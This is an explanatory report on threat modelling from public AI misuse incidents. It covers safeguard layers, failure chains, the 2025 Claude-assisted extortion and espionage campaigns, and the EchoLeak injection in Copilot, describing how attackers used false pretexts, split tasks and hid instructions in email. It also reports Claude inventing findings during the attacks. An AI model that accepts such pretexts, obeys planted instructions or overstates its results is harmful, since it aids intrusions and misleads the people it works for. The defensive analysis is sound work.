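# Using public jailbreak incidents in threat modelling without reproducing the attack

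## Jailbreaks, safeguards and what a threat model takes from an incident

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and produces behaviour the developer meant to block. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with malicious software or weapons, and add further checks around the models. People have looked for ways round these measures since the first AI chatbots were released to the public, and some publish what they find. The companies also publish accounts of misuse and of their own tests. Safety engineers read this public record to learn which defences failed, in what order, and what would have stopped the harm. They can do most of that work without the text of the attack, and a text that still works would help an attacker at least as much as it helps them.

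Developers define "jailbreak" differently. Anthropic counts any unusual way of prompting that bypasses a model's safeguards and unblocks what they were meant to prevent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its flagship model, describes jailbreaks as prompts "designed to circumvent model refusal training", which is only one safeguard among several. A prompt that defeats this training but is stopped by a separate filter is a jailbreak in OpenAI's sense but not in Anthropic's, because it hasn't unblocked anything. Anthropic's definition suits threat modelling better, because an attacker gains nothing until every safeguard in the way has failed.

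Jailbreaks can also be universal, meaning that one technique unblocks a whole class of harmful requests, or narrow, meaning that it unblocks only a specific behaviour. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives "Do Anything Now" as the classic universal jailbreak. Early ChatGPT users could add this passage to almost any request, whether about hacking, weapons or sex. It is now only of historical interest, and dates from a time when an attacker usually had to get past one machine-learning system rather than several.

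In a prompt injection, somebody other than the user plants instructions in content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model acts for that person instead of the user. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. The terms are used loosely, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) uses "prompt injection" for inputs that get round safeguards in general.

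The payload is the exact text or input that carries out an attack. A safeguard is any measure against misuse. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, limits the term to technical interventions by developers, but here it also covers account bans and access limits, because they can stop attackers too. A threat model is a structured account of who might attack a system, how, with what result, and what stands in the way. Engineers who build one from imagination alone may well include brilliant attackers and overlook unsophisticated, persistent ones. Building or checking the model against a documented incident, called a reference event, partly corrects for this.

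### The layers of a deployed system

RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, distinguishes an AI model, the trained network alone, from an AI system, the larger thing a company builds with the model. An attacker normally faces the system and meets its defences in roughly the following order.

Access controls determine who may use the model and for what. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) limits the model's advanced cybersecurity work at first to a small group of testers, followed by a wider programme for defenders. The case for such limits is that some requests look the same whoever sends them. A hired security tester and a criminal both want to break into a machine. The difference, as Anthropic puts it, is who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and a prompt is poor evidence of either.

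The next safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer uses feedback from people or other AI models to teach the model to decline harmful requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Despite this large gain, Astra did not refuse about one request in twelve. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on safeguards for Google's Gemini models, states that such training is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse.

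Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Some read the model's internal activity instead of its text. The Gemini paper calls monitors of this kind standard for frontier models. Anthropic describes a "safety margin", a band of mostly harmless requests that its classifiers block on purpose, so that a request must look clearly safe to get through. A wider margin stops more attacks but obstructs more legitimate users. Anthropic made the margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for its earlier models. Classifiers can miss an attack that spreads a harmful purpose over several innocent-looking messages, so *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends that filters take the conversation's history into account.

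Monitoring covers a longer stretch of time, and much of it happens after the model has answered. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, describes automated tools that flag accounts and trained staff who read the flagged material in context, because the tools can detect a signal without capturing the intent behind it. This review may come too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it can catch a pattern that no single message shows.

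Enforcement is the company's response to a confirmed case. OpenAI says it disables the account, bans the user's other accounts, tries to stop the person from opening new ones, hears appeals, and notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

A published list of safeguards shows little more than what the developer intends. xAI, the developer of Grok, lists safety training, system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and input and output filters among its safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) still scored xAI's deployment measures at 19%, noting that xAI mentioned the training without giving details and did not tie the prompts and filters to a specific risk threshold.

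### Why developers stack imperfect layers

None of these layers works every time, so the usual approach is to combine them, which Bengio and colleagues call defence-in-depth. They draw each layer as a slice of Swiss cheese, and an attack gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up.

How much protection this buys depends on why the holes are where they are. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) contrasts a total failure probability of 0.01 with one of 0.0000000001, which is what multiplication gives if the layers fail independently and harm requires all of them to fail together. (Five layers that each fail once in a hundred times produce that figure.) Independence does all the work in this sum. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write out the exact expression for two layers that check the same input, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are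 the shares of attacks that each lets through and ρ is the correlation between their failures:

share that passes both = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose each of two layers lets through 10% of attacks. If their failures are uncorrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do, which is more than five times as many but still well below the 10% that would get past either layer alone. Correlation reduces the benefit of a second layer, but eliminates it only if the second layer blocks nothing that the first lets through.

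Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked seven safeguards placed around two small, older open models. Under their main attack on the weaker model, one classifier cut the success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. A second kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past that classifier 19% of the time. The safeguards' failures overlapped, but the experiment could not show whether the safeguards shared a weakness or some harmful requests were easier to get answered. The assembled stack also had a false-refusal rate of 83%, higher than the 60% predicted from measuring the safeguards separately. These numbers are not estimates for current commercial systems. The more durable finding is that a safeguard's strength depends on the stack, the attacker and the model.

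*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) objects to the Swiss cheese model because it treats failure as random, when risk depends on how a system is built. The objection is stronger for jailbreaks than for industrial accidents, since attackers look for places where the holes line up. This is why it helps to combine layers that fail for different reasons. For example, rewording a prompt may get it past a classifier, but it won't restore a banned account. The layers can be worth having without being perfect. ARI, a US advocacy group, describes the aim of security as making attacks more difficult, expensive and risky.

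### The failure chain

A failure chain is the sequence of conditions and failed defences that leads from an attacker's aim to the resulting harm. The table shows its six links using an invented case of fraud against small firms.

| Link | What to record | Invented case | What could have broken the chain here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor and aim | Who attacks, and what for | A fraudster with little technical skill wants small firms to pay false invoices | Arrest for an earlier fraud |
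| Access | How the actor reaches the model | He opens an ordinary account under a false name | An identity check |
| Safeguard failure | Which defences failed, and in what order | The model declines at first; a jailbreak then gets past its refusal training; no classifier covers fraud | A classifier for fraud |
| Capability obtained | What the actor can now do that he could not do before | He has convincing letters in three languages, where he used to manage clumsy ones in one | Answers too general to be of use |
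| Act in the world | What the actor does with it | He writes to 400 firms | A spam filter at the email provider |
| Harm | Who loses what | Two firms pay | A bank that queries the transfer |

Detection and response can stop an attack at any step, so they have no row of their own. Suppose the company's monitoring flags the account on the third day and staff ban it after 250 letters have gone out. Two firms have already paid, but the ban stops letters to the other 150 on his list. An account that recorded only "safeguards bypassed" would omit the ban's partial success and the most useful lesson, that faster review would have helped.

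The third row needs particular care because a news report may describe two different failures as a bypass. In one, a classifier misjudged a request, and in the other, nobody had built a classifier for that kind of request. The two need different repairs. The gap in the example is plausible, since Anthropic places fraud and scams without a cyber element outside the scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers and says that separate classifiers cover only some of the topics left out.

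In the fourth row, engineers record the capability gain, meaning what the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools already available. If the fraudster could have copied equally good letters from a website, the safeguards failed but he gained almost nothing. Many public incidents stop at this row because a researcher obtained the forbidden output and did nothing with it. Engineers then leave the remaining rows empty or label them as conjecture. They need to get the order of events right before adding probabilities or branching diagrams (fault trees).

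### Leaving out the payload

The chain excludes the attacker's exact words, partly as a precaution and partly because they would be a poor unit of analysis even if they were harmless.

A threat model built around the text of one jailbreak may be out of date within weeks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) observe in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and OpenAI retests new models against the jailbreaks it found in earlier rounds. Payloads are also easy to vary. Bengio and colleagues cite one crowd-sourced study that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks, too many for an engineer to reason about one by one. Engineers can instead reason about a failure class, a group of incidents in which the same kind of defence failed for the same kind of reason.

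Whether a payload works also depends on the model it is used against. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of adversarial prompts that other AI models had written to defeat GPT models. Astra refused most of them, and its two predecessors refused fewer. OpenAI acknowledges that part of this gap comes from the choice of prompts, which were meant to break the earlier models. This selection effect is useful to a threat modeller because it shows that prompts that work against one model can mostly fail against its successor.

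When a report leaves out the payload, outside readers cannot confirm that the bypass worked, try it on another system, or judge how much skill it took. They also cannot be sure whether two reports describe the same technique, because reports may use different names for one technique or the same name for different ones. A developer's claim to have fixed the problem is harder to check too, because a patch that stops one wording may miss similar ones. The developer and a trusted tester can settle most of these points by sharing the payload privately, but everyone else has to be less confident about them.

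### Kinds of public record

How far to lower it depends on who wrote the record and what they were in a position to see.

A developer's threat report describes misuse that the company found on its own service. Because the company holds the account logs, its report is the best public evidence that people with real aims used a model in a certain way. Such reports usually omit the prompts and contain little about misuse the company missed or what happened to the victims. The company is also judging its own product. According to the technology news site Dataconomy, OpenAI said that it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024 and that its models had not given attackers new offensive capabilities. Outsiders cannot repeat the assessment behind the second claim without the logs. Published reports may also leave out serious events because companies prefer not to disclose them.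 LawAI, a legal research group, gives this reluctance as one reason for mandatory reporting.

System cards report how a named model behaved in tests that its developer ran before or around release. The test conditions matter more than the headline result. OpenAI notes that its jailbreak tests of Astra cover the main model without the production safeguards, and therefore measure one layer of protection. The results may understate how well the product's users are protected. They can also overstate the model's resistance to jailbreaks, since a fixed set of prompts contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of. Astra never attacked the planted targets in a different test in the same card, but OpenAI warns that this result does not establish how the model would behave in other settings. OpenAI also amended the card on three dates in its first month, once to correct health scores from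 a misconfigured evaluation, so anyone who cites a card should record the version.

A security advisory is a notice from a vendor or a researcher about a flaw in a product. It normally lists the affected product and whether a fix exists, which makes it strong evidence that the flaw was real, but it often doesn't show whether anyone exploited the flaw before the fix. An engineer can therefore use it with some confidence as evidence of the safeguard failure, but needs other sources to identify an actor and a harm.

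Outside tests are run by people who did not build the system. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) said that the AI Security Institute's testers had jailbroken every model they had tried. As a rough measure of progress, he gave the time it took, which was about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Such results show that a skilled and determined team can succeed, but not that a criminal has. The testers normally withhold the technique. When the finding itself also stays private, even its severity can remain in dispute, as with the jailbreak behind the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. CNAS reports that Anthropic said it had seen only "verbal evidence" of that jailbreak.

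A social-media claim is the weakest of these records, but it has some value. A screenshot shows at most that a model once produced a certain output. It seldom shows the settings, the number of attempts, or whether the answer was correct. Such posts are often compatible with the system card they seem to refute. Davies reports that his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful content, because developers concentrate their defences on a few subjects. A card can therefore accurately report strong protection against biological misuse while a post shows the same model producing abusive text. Before treating two records as contradictory, an engineer should check that they concern the same subject, the same version of the model and the same layers.

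## The 2025 extortion and espionage campaigns run with Claude

In 2025 Anthropic disclosed two campaigns in which attackers used its model Claude to break into organisations' computer systems. A lone criminal ran the first to extort money. Anthropic attributes the second, a spying operation, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Both used Claude Code, a programming tool that lets the model work as an agent, running commands and reacting to the results. Anthropic labels such attackers GTG, for "Generative Threat Group", followed by a number.

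The two cases are useful reference events because they involve both an actor and real victims, but nearly all the evidence comes from one company. In both campaigns the operators lied to the model about who was asking and why, and in the espionage campaign they also split the work into parts that looked harmless.

### The extortion campaign

The criminal, GTG-2002, targeted government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) counts at least 17 organisations in a month, but describes them only as "potentially" affected. It does not separate the attacks that ended in theft from those that did not.

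Claude helped at every stage. It searched for weak points of entry, assisted during break-ins, wrote malware and sorted the stolen files. It also read victims' financial records to estimate how much each might pay, and drafted the ransom notes. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files rather than lock them, the usual ransomware tactic. Anthropic gives the demands as $75,000 to $500,000 in one passage and as "occasionally exceeding $500,000" in another. It does not say whether anyone paid.

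Anthropic also gives no figure for the model's share of the work, and its descriptions of that share differ. In August it wrote that Claude had made both tactical and strategic decisions. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, went further in an interview quoted in OODAloop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November, contrasting the case with the espionage campaign, Anthropic wrote that humans had "remained very much in the loop". These statements can all be true, since a person can direct an operation that the model carries out. But an engineer who cites only the interview will overstate how autonomous the campaign was.

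The August report also gives no detection date, and only the November report places the findings in June 2025. Neither report gives the day the criminal started, so nobody outside Anthropic can work out how long the accounts stayed open. After finding the accounts, Anthropic banned them, shared technical indicators with partners, added a detection method and began to build a classifier for this kind of activity. The work on a new classifier suggests that the failure was partly due to a missing defence, not only to an existing one that misjudged the activity.

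Anthropic illustrated the case with simulated ransom notes and summaries, in which bracketed descriptions replace the operative details. This is a sensible way to leave out a payload, but because the illustrations are simulated, they are not evidence, and nobody should quote them as the criminal's or the model's own words.

### The espionage campaign

Anthropic detected the second group, GTG-1002, in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 entities, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Over the ten days after detection, staff traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the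 authorities. The company publicly disclosed the campaign on 13 November.

Some press coverage did not distinguish targets from victims. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by saying that Anthropic claimed the group had breached at least 30 organisations. A threat model based on that sentence would overstate the group's success rate several times over.

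Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the *tactical* work independently, based on the tempo, volume and pattern of requests. This is the most quoted figure, often without the word "tactical". People did the other 10 to 20%. They chose the targets, approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen passwords, and decided which data to take. In a shorter web summary, Anthropic counts "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each hacking campaign.

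The full report gives two examples of how the work was divided. In one, the model works for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spends two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In the other, the model spends two to six hours on a database and the operator five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time in these examples is between about 1% and 14%, which is mostly lower than Anthropic's estimate of the human share of effort, so the percentage depends on whether one counts time or effort.

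It also leaves out the preparation. Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework around the model was the hardest part, and that people did it. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. On this account, what the group gained from Claude was labour. It mostly used open-source security tools that anyone can download, and Claude let a few operators run them against many targets at once.

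The House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) records that Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that looks for advanced risks, repeated the 80 to 90% estimate under oath in December 2025. His testimony adds some weight, because a false statement to Congress has consequences, but it is not a second source. Anthropic's web summary at first claimed that the model had made thousands of requests per second. A day later the company corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, "often multiple per second". Anyone who copied the first version has a rate that is too high by a factor of several hundred or more.

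Claude's errors limited the campaign. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators therefore had to check every result, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A threat modeller can record the errors as something that slowed this group down, but should not enter them as a safeguard, because nobody designed them to stop an attacker and a better model would make fewer.

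### The two failure chains

The table maps both campaigns onto the six links of a failure chain. "Blank" marks details missing from Anthropic's accounts. The last column lists defences that could have acted at each link, which are this report's judgement, not Anthropic's findings.

| Link | Extortion (GTG-2002) | Espionage (GTG-1002) | What could have acted here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor and aim | One criminal, seeking money. Blank: identity | A Chinese state-sponsored group, in Anthropic's assessment, seeking intelligence | Arrest, in the criminal's case; very little in the other |
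| Access | Accounts with Claude Code. Blank: how many, and under what names | Several accounts, behind the group's own network infrastructure. Blank: how many, and under what names | Proof of identity and authorisation before advanced security work |
| Safeguard failure | The model accepted a false account of the work. Blank: refusals, and which classifiers were running | The model accepted a false account and harmless-looking parts; monitoring caught the activity later. Blank: refusals, and the date of the first request | A classifier for this activity; monitoring across sessions and accounts |
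| Capability obtained | The labour of a team, for one person | The labour of about ten people, with unreliable results. Blank: how much ordinary automation would have achieved | Blocks on requests for malicious software or mass data theft |
| Act in the world | Break-ins and theft. Blank: how many of the 17 or more | About 30 targets, a handful of intrusions. Blank: why the other attempts failed | Victims' own patching, login protection and network monitoring |
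| Harm | Theft of medical, financial and personal records; ransom demands. Blank: payments and publication | Theft of private data. Blank: whose, how much, and its later use | Holding less data; quick warnings, so that victims can cancel stolen passwords |

The blanks in the third row matter most to an engineer. Anthropic explains how the operators got the model to help, but not how often it declined first. If Claude refused half of the early requests, refusal training slowed the attackers, but if it refused none, the training was useless against this approach. The start dates are also missing, so nobody can estimate how much of the harm a review one week faster would have prevented.

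In the espionage case, Anthropic says that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the group had used its network infrastructure to get around Anthropic's safeguards and detection before the company noticed. The November report does not describe this failure. It seems, then, that the group got past two layers (the checks on who was connecting and the model's training) and that a third, the detection of activity over time, caught it late.

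A user can easily lie to a model about being a security tester. A check at the access link makes the lie harder to use, because the user must prove the claim to a person or a verification system instead of just asserting it to the model. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic now sends higher-risk work that is useful to both attackers and defenders through a verification programme for security professionals.

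The espionage group mostly used well-known tools, so its targets' ordinary network security had a fair chance of detecting it, which may be one reason most of the intrusions failed. In the extortion case, backups, the standard remedy for ransomware, would not have helped against a threat to publish stolen data.

### Why single requests mislead

GTG-1002 exploited the fact that a hired tester's requests resemble an attacker's. Anthropic says the group's framework broke its attacks into technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. A classifier that evaluates one request at a time may therefore miss the attack even if it classifies every request correctly.

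Several requests from the same account can provide much stronger evidence of an attack than one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 1,000 accounts doing security work belongs to an attacker, and that an attacker's account is twice as likely as a legitimate one to make a certain kind of request. One such request raises the probability that the account belongs to an attacker from 0.1% to about 0.2%, which is too low to justify banning the customer. Ten raise it to about 51%, if each is independent evidence.

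In practice, similar requests do not each count fully as evidence, because a genuine tester on a long job will also send ten of them, and the tenth adds very little. How the requests fit together is better evidence. A tester normally works for one client at a time, within agreed limits. The espionage group worked against several unrelated organisations in parallel and had the model sort stolen data by its intelligence value. But a large security firm also serves many clients at once, so this monitoring works best when the company can ask the customer for proof of authorisation.

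Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, provide some evidence that counting an attacker's techniques is not enough to judge the risk. They studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched the behaviour to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, while the median account used 16. But dozens of accounts they rated as medium risk used a similar number to GTG-1002, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The researchers conclude that GTG-1002 stood out for how it used an agent to chain techniques together.

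That conclusion is plausible, though the study only partly supports it. The group received the highest possible risk score, but the score also counts the actor's threat profile and the attack's impact, and a state group that breaks into government systems would rank high on both without any agent. More importantly, the sample includes only banned accounts. Without legitimate testers for comparison, the study cannot show how many honest customers a monitor looking for chained techniques would flag by mistake.

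The espionage framework tracked its progress and combined results across many sessions, and the model could resume a campaign after several days. Monitoring a single session would have covered only a fragment of this activity. Monitoring a whole account covers more, but an actor can divide the work among several accounts, which the company then has to link through shared infrastructure or behaviour. Monitoring more sessions and accounts together provides more evidence but also adds delay.

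Checks on single requests are still useful because they can act before the model does. In the extortion campaign, Claude wrote ransom notes with deadlines and threats to publish patients' records, which splitting the work into innocent parts cannot explain. Such a request is hard to reconcile with a security test, however the user introduces it, and a classifier can recognise it without seeing earlier requests. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now have real-time blocks on prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware or mass data theft, and that the company is developing separate signals for multistep misuse. The two campaigns suggest that Anthropic needs both the real-time blocks and the signals for multistep misuse.

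### The dispute over the evidence

Security researchers questioned the espionage report within a day of its release. They complained mainly that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that defenders can search for on their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing products already detected the techniques. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that Anthropic did not answer the site's requests for technical information.

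In reply, Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to give them to the general public. This answers the charge that no defender received anything, but it does not help small organisations without such an agreement, and independent researchers still cannot check Anthropic's account.

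For a threat model of an AI system, however, other omissions matter more than the indicators. The indicators could confirm that somebody broke into certain networks from certain addresses, but not that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work or how its safeguards failed, because that evidence is in Anthropic's logs. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, raised questions closer to those an engineer needs answered. She gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack, but CyberScoop quotes her as saying that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had stepped in, or how reliable the model's results were.

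Easterly also wanted to see prompts and code samples, which could help an imitator. Most of the other missing details are counts and dates. Anthropic could publish the number of refusals, the date of the first malicious request and the safeguard that raised the first alarm without giving anyone a usable attack. The need to keep prompts and code secret therefore doesn't explain why the third row of the table has so many blanks.

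Other critics doubted the story itself. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get these models to comply when nobody else can. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes him asking why the models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time. But Anthropic's figure measures the model's share of the tactical work, not how often it complied with requests. Anthropic did not publish the number of refusals, which makes Tentler's suspicion harder to dismiss.

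The attribution to China is also hard to check. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state groups, targets that would suit China's Ministry of State Security, activity during office hours with weekends off, and an apparent pause on a Chinese holiday. He said he could not reveal everything. According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that the country does not support hacking. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state group would choose a major American model, where detection was likely, and wondered whether the group wanted to be seen.

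The campaign very probably took place. Anthropic described it to the authorities, to affected organisations and to Congress, and some of these could have contradicted it. The degree of autonomy is less certain, because it rests on one company's reading of its own logs. The attribution makes little difference to the safeguard row of the chain, because a false story that works for a spy will also work for a criminal.

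### Campaigns in 2026

The pattern recurred, at least on Anthropic's own service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It states that the operating model of the November 2025 case has spread to every class of actor the company investigated, and that anyone can now download frameworks that reproduce much of that model.

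The state cases include a Russian espionage actor who targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. The criminals included suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of them broke into a software company and extracted the data of roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. A single French-speaking activist attacked 42 political and related organisations and breached at least 14. That success rate is higher than GTG-1002's, but the targets were different and probably easier to breach.

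Some later actors had also found ways to deal with the model's mistakes. One Russian-speaking criminal's workflow retested each reported finding before accepting it, and a Chinese-speaking group instructed its agents to require evidence. In 2025 the operators had to do much of this checking themselves. The obstacle Anthropic described in November 2025 was smaller within a year, which is a good reason to have left it out of the list of safeguards.

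More autonomy did not always mean more harm. Anthropic notes that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. An engineer who ranks incidents by the model's autonomy would rank some of the worst ones too low.

These cases are better evidence about what attackers do with a model than about jailbreaks. Anthropic describes the break-ins at length but says little about how the actors got past Claude's safeguards, so the third link is again mostly blank. The cases also don't show how common such misuse is, because the company chose the most notable and novel ones. It found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger cyber safeguards than the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models that the attackers used. That is encouraging, but it covers only misuse that the company detected. The report answers one complaint from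 2025 by including indicators, such as internet addresses and domains, for several groups.

Anthropic believes its cases probably reflect patterns across all frontier models, although it can observe only the use of Claude. CyberScoop mentions researchers at New York University who built a similar framework around a public version of ChatGPT and automated large parts of a ransomware attack. Their work makes it unlikely that the method depends on some peculiarity of Claude, but it was a research demonstration and doesn't show that criminals are using other models in the same way.

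The 2026 cases also show a weakness in monitoring by account. Businesses connect their software to a model with an API key, which identifies the customer for access and billing. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys and mixed its traffic with that of the keys' owners. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To Anthropic, such requests appear to come from an established customer with no history of abuse. A sudden change in that customer's behaviour can still raise an alarm, but banning the account then punishes the victim of the theft, and an attacker with more stolen keys can switch to another.

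## EchoLeak: hidden instructions in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that would have let an outsider instruct a company's AI assistant by emailing an employee, whereas the attackers in the Claude campaigns instructed the model directly. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails, documents and chats and passing what it finds to a language model. The security firm Aim Security discovered and named the flaw. Microsoft published an advisory on 11 June 2025 under CVE-2025-32711, the flaw's number in the standard catalogue of software flaws.

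EchoLeak is a prompt injection rather than a jailbreak, because the user would have been the victim. It still belongs in a threat model of AI misuse because it shows how much can go wrong in the system around a model, even when nobody has persuaded the model to do something it would normally refuse.

### What an outsider could have taken

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper on attacks that combine several weaknesses of AI agents, describes a controlled demonstration in which an email caused Copilot to retrieve data from outside that email and place it in a request the attacker could observe. According to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the data at risk included chat histories, documents and files on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. The employee did not have to click on anything, so the press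 called the flaw "zero-click".

Copilot's access rules limited the possible loss, because the assistant can use only what the employee is allowed to see (heise online, *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*). An email to a finance director would therefore have put more at risk than one to a trainee.

There is no known victim. Microsoft marked the flaw as not exploited in its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The US cybersecurity agency CISA also entered "none" for exploitation three days after publication, according to the official record, available from the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). These two entries are probably not independent evidence, since Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and Microsoft is best placed to notice an attack.

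ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT that was also demonstrated in 2025, illustrates the difficulty. A crafted email led OpenAI's Deep Research agent to send out private data from the user's inbox. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's own monitoring might not have detected the leak. For a hosted assistant, "no known exploitation" mostly means that the vendor has found none.

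### The fix and the two severity scores

The finders reported the flaw to Microsoft privately before anyone published it, an example of coordinated disclosure. Sophos' *June Patch Tuesday digs into 67 bugs* notes that Microsoft had already deployed the fix when it released the advisory, and Field Effect dates the fix to May. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

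A server-side fix reaches every customer at once, but customers cannot inspect it. The official record contains no version number, no description of what Microsoft changed, and no date for Aim Security's report of the flaw. Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 9 April, but vendors can reserve numbers in advance, so this does not prove it knew of the flaw by then. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the record how long the flaw stayed open or which change fixed it.

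Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or "critical", on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5, or "high". Both agreed that an attacker could work over the network, without special privileges or any action by the victim, and that the loss of confidentiality would be high. They disagreed on two other points:

- **Scope.** This measures whether a flaw in one component lets an attacker affect resources under a different security authority. Microsoft judged that it did, and NVD judged that it did not.
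- **Integrity.** This measures whether the attacker could alter data. Microsoft entered "low" and NVD "none".

Under the standard CVSS formula, changing only the scope raises NVD's score from 7.5 to 8.6, and changing the integrity entry as well raises it to 9.3. Most of the gap therefore comes from a disagreement about where a security boundary lies, which is hard to settle for an assistant that can read nearly everything its user can.

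GCVE also shows an automated forecast, dated November 2026, of about a 7% chance of exploitation. Microsoft had fixed the flaw more than a year earlier, so this number is not useful in a threat model.

### The separations that failed

A trust boundary is a line between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. EchoLeak crossed two of them.

Copilot should have separated outside content from instructions. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as a single body of text, called its context. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) attributes prompt injection to the fact that models cannot reliably distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted data. SQL injection is a related problem in older software, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname.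 Programmers can prevent this by sending the form entry to the database separately from the real command, so that the database never runs the entry as a command. Language models have no equally dependable separation, because both the instructions and the data are ordinary language.

The other boundary should have separated private data from outgoing channels. Copilot handled the outsider's email together with internal documents, and its output could trigger an external request. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data and a means of communicating externally. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. An assistant that could not read incoming email or internal documents would be of little use to an office worker, so restricting the outgoing channel is usually the least disruptive choice.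 Even with that restriction, a planted instruction could still distort the answer that the employee reads.

Copilot's access rules could not prevent the theft, even if they worked as designed. They checked only whether the employee was entitled to read a document, which he was, and not whose instructions Copilot was following when it fetched the document. Security engineers call such a program a "confused deputy" because it uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

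### How EchoLeak differs from a jailbreak

The safeguards worth having against an injection differ from those against a jailbreak, because in an injection the company has to protect its user rather than protect other people from that user.

Identity checks and account bans do little against an attacker who needs no account. Refusal training may not help much either, because finding a document and passing on its contents are normal tasks for an office assistant. A request for confirmation can protect an employee who did not know that data was about to leave the company, although it is useless against a jailbreaker, who will agree to it. Even for employees, it only reduces the risk, because some will approve the transfer without reading the warning.

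The location of the flaw also differs, because the same model could be safe in one product and dangerous in another, depending on what data and channels the product gives it. A vendor can therefore often close a particular route by changing only the product. This makes injection flaws fit well in the CVE system, which was built around products, vendors and fixes, but the entry for EchoLeak gives little detail. Microsoft assigned it to a broad category for injection flaws of all kinds, so an engineer needs the scholarly account to learn which separations failed.

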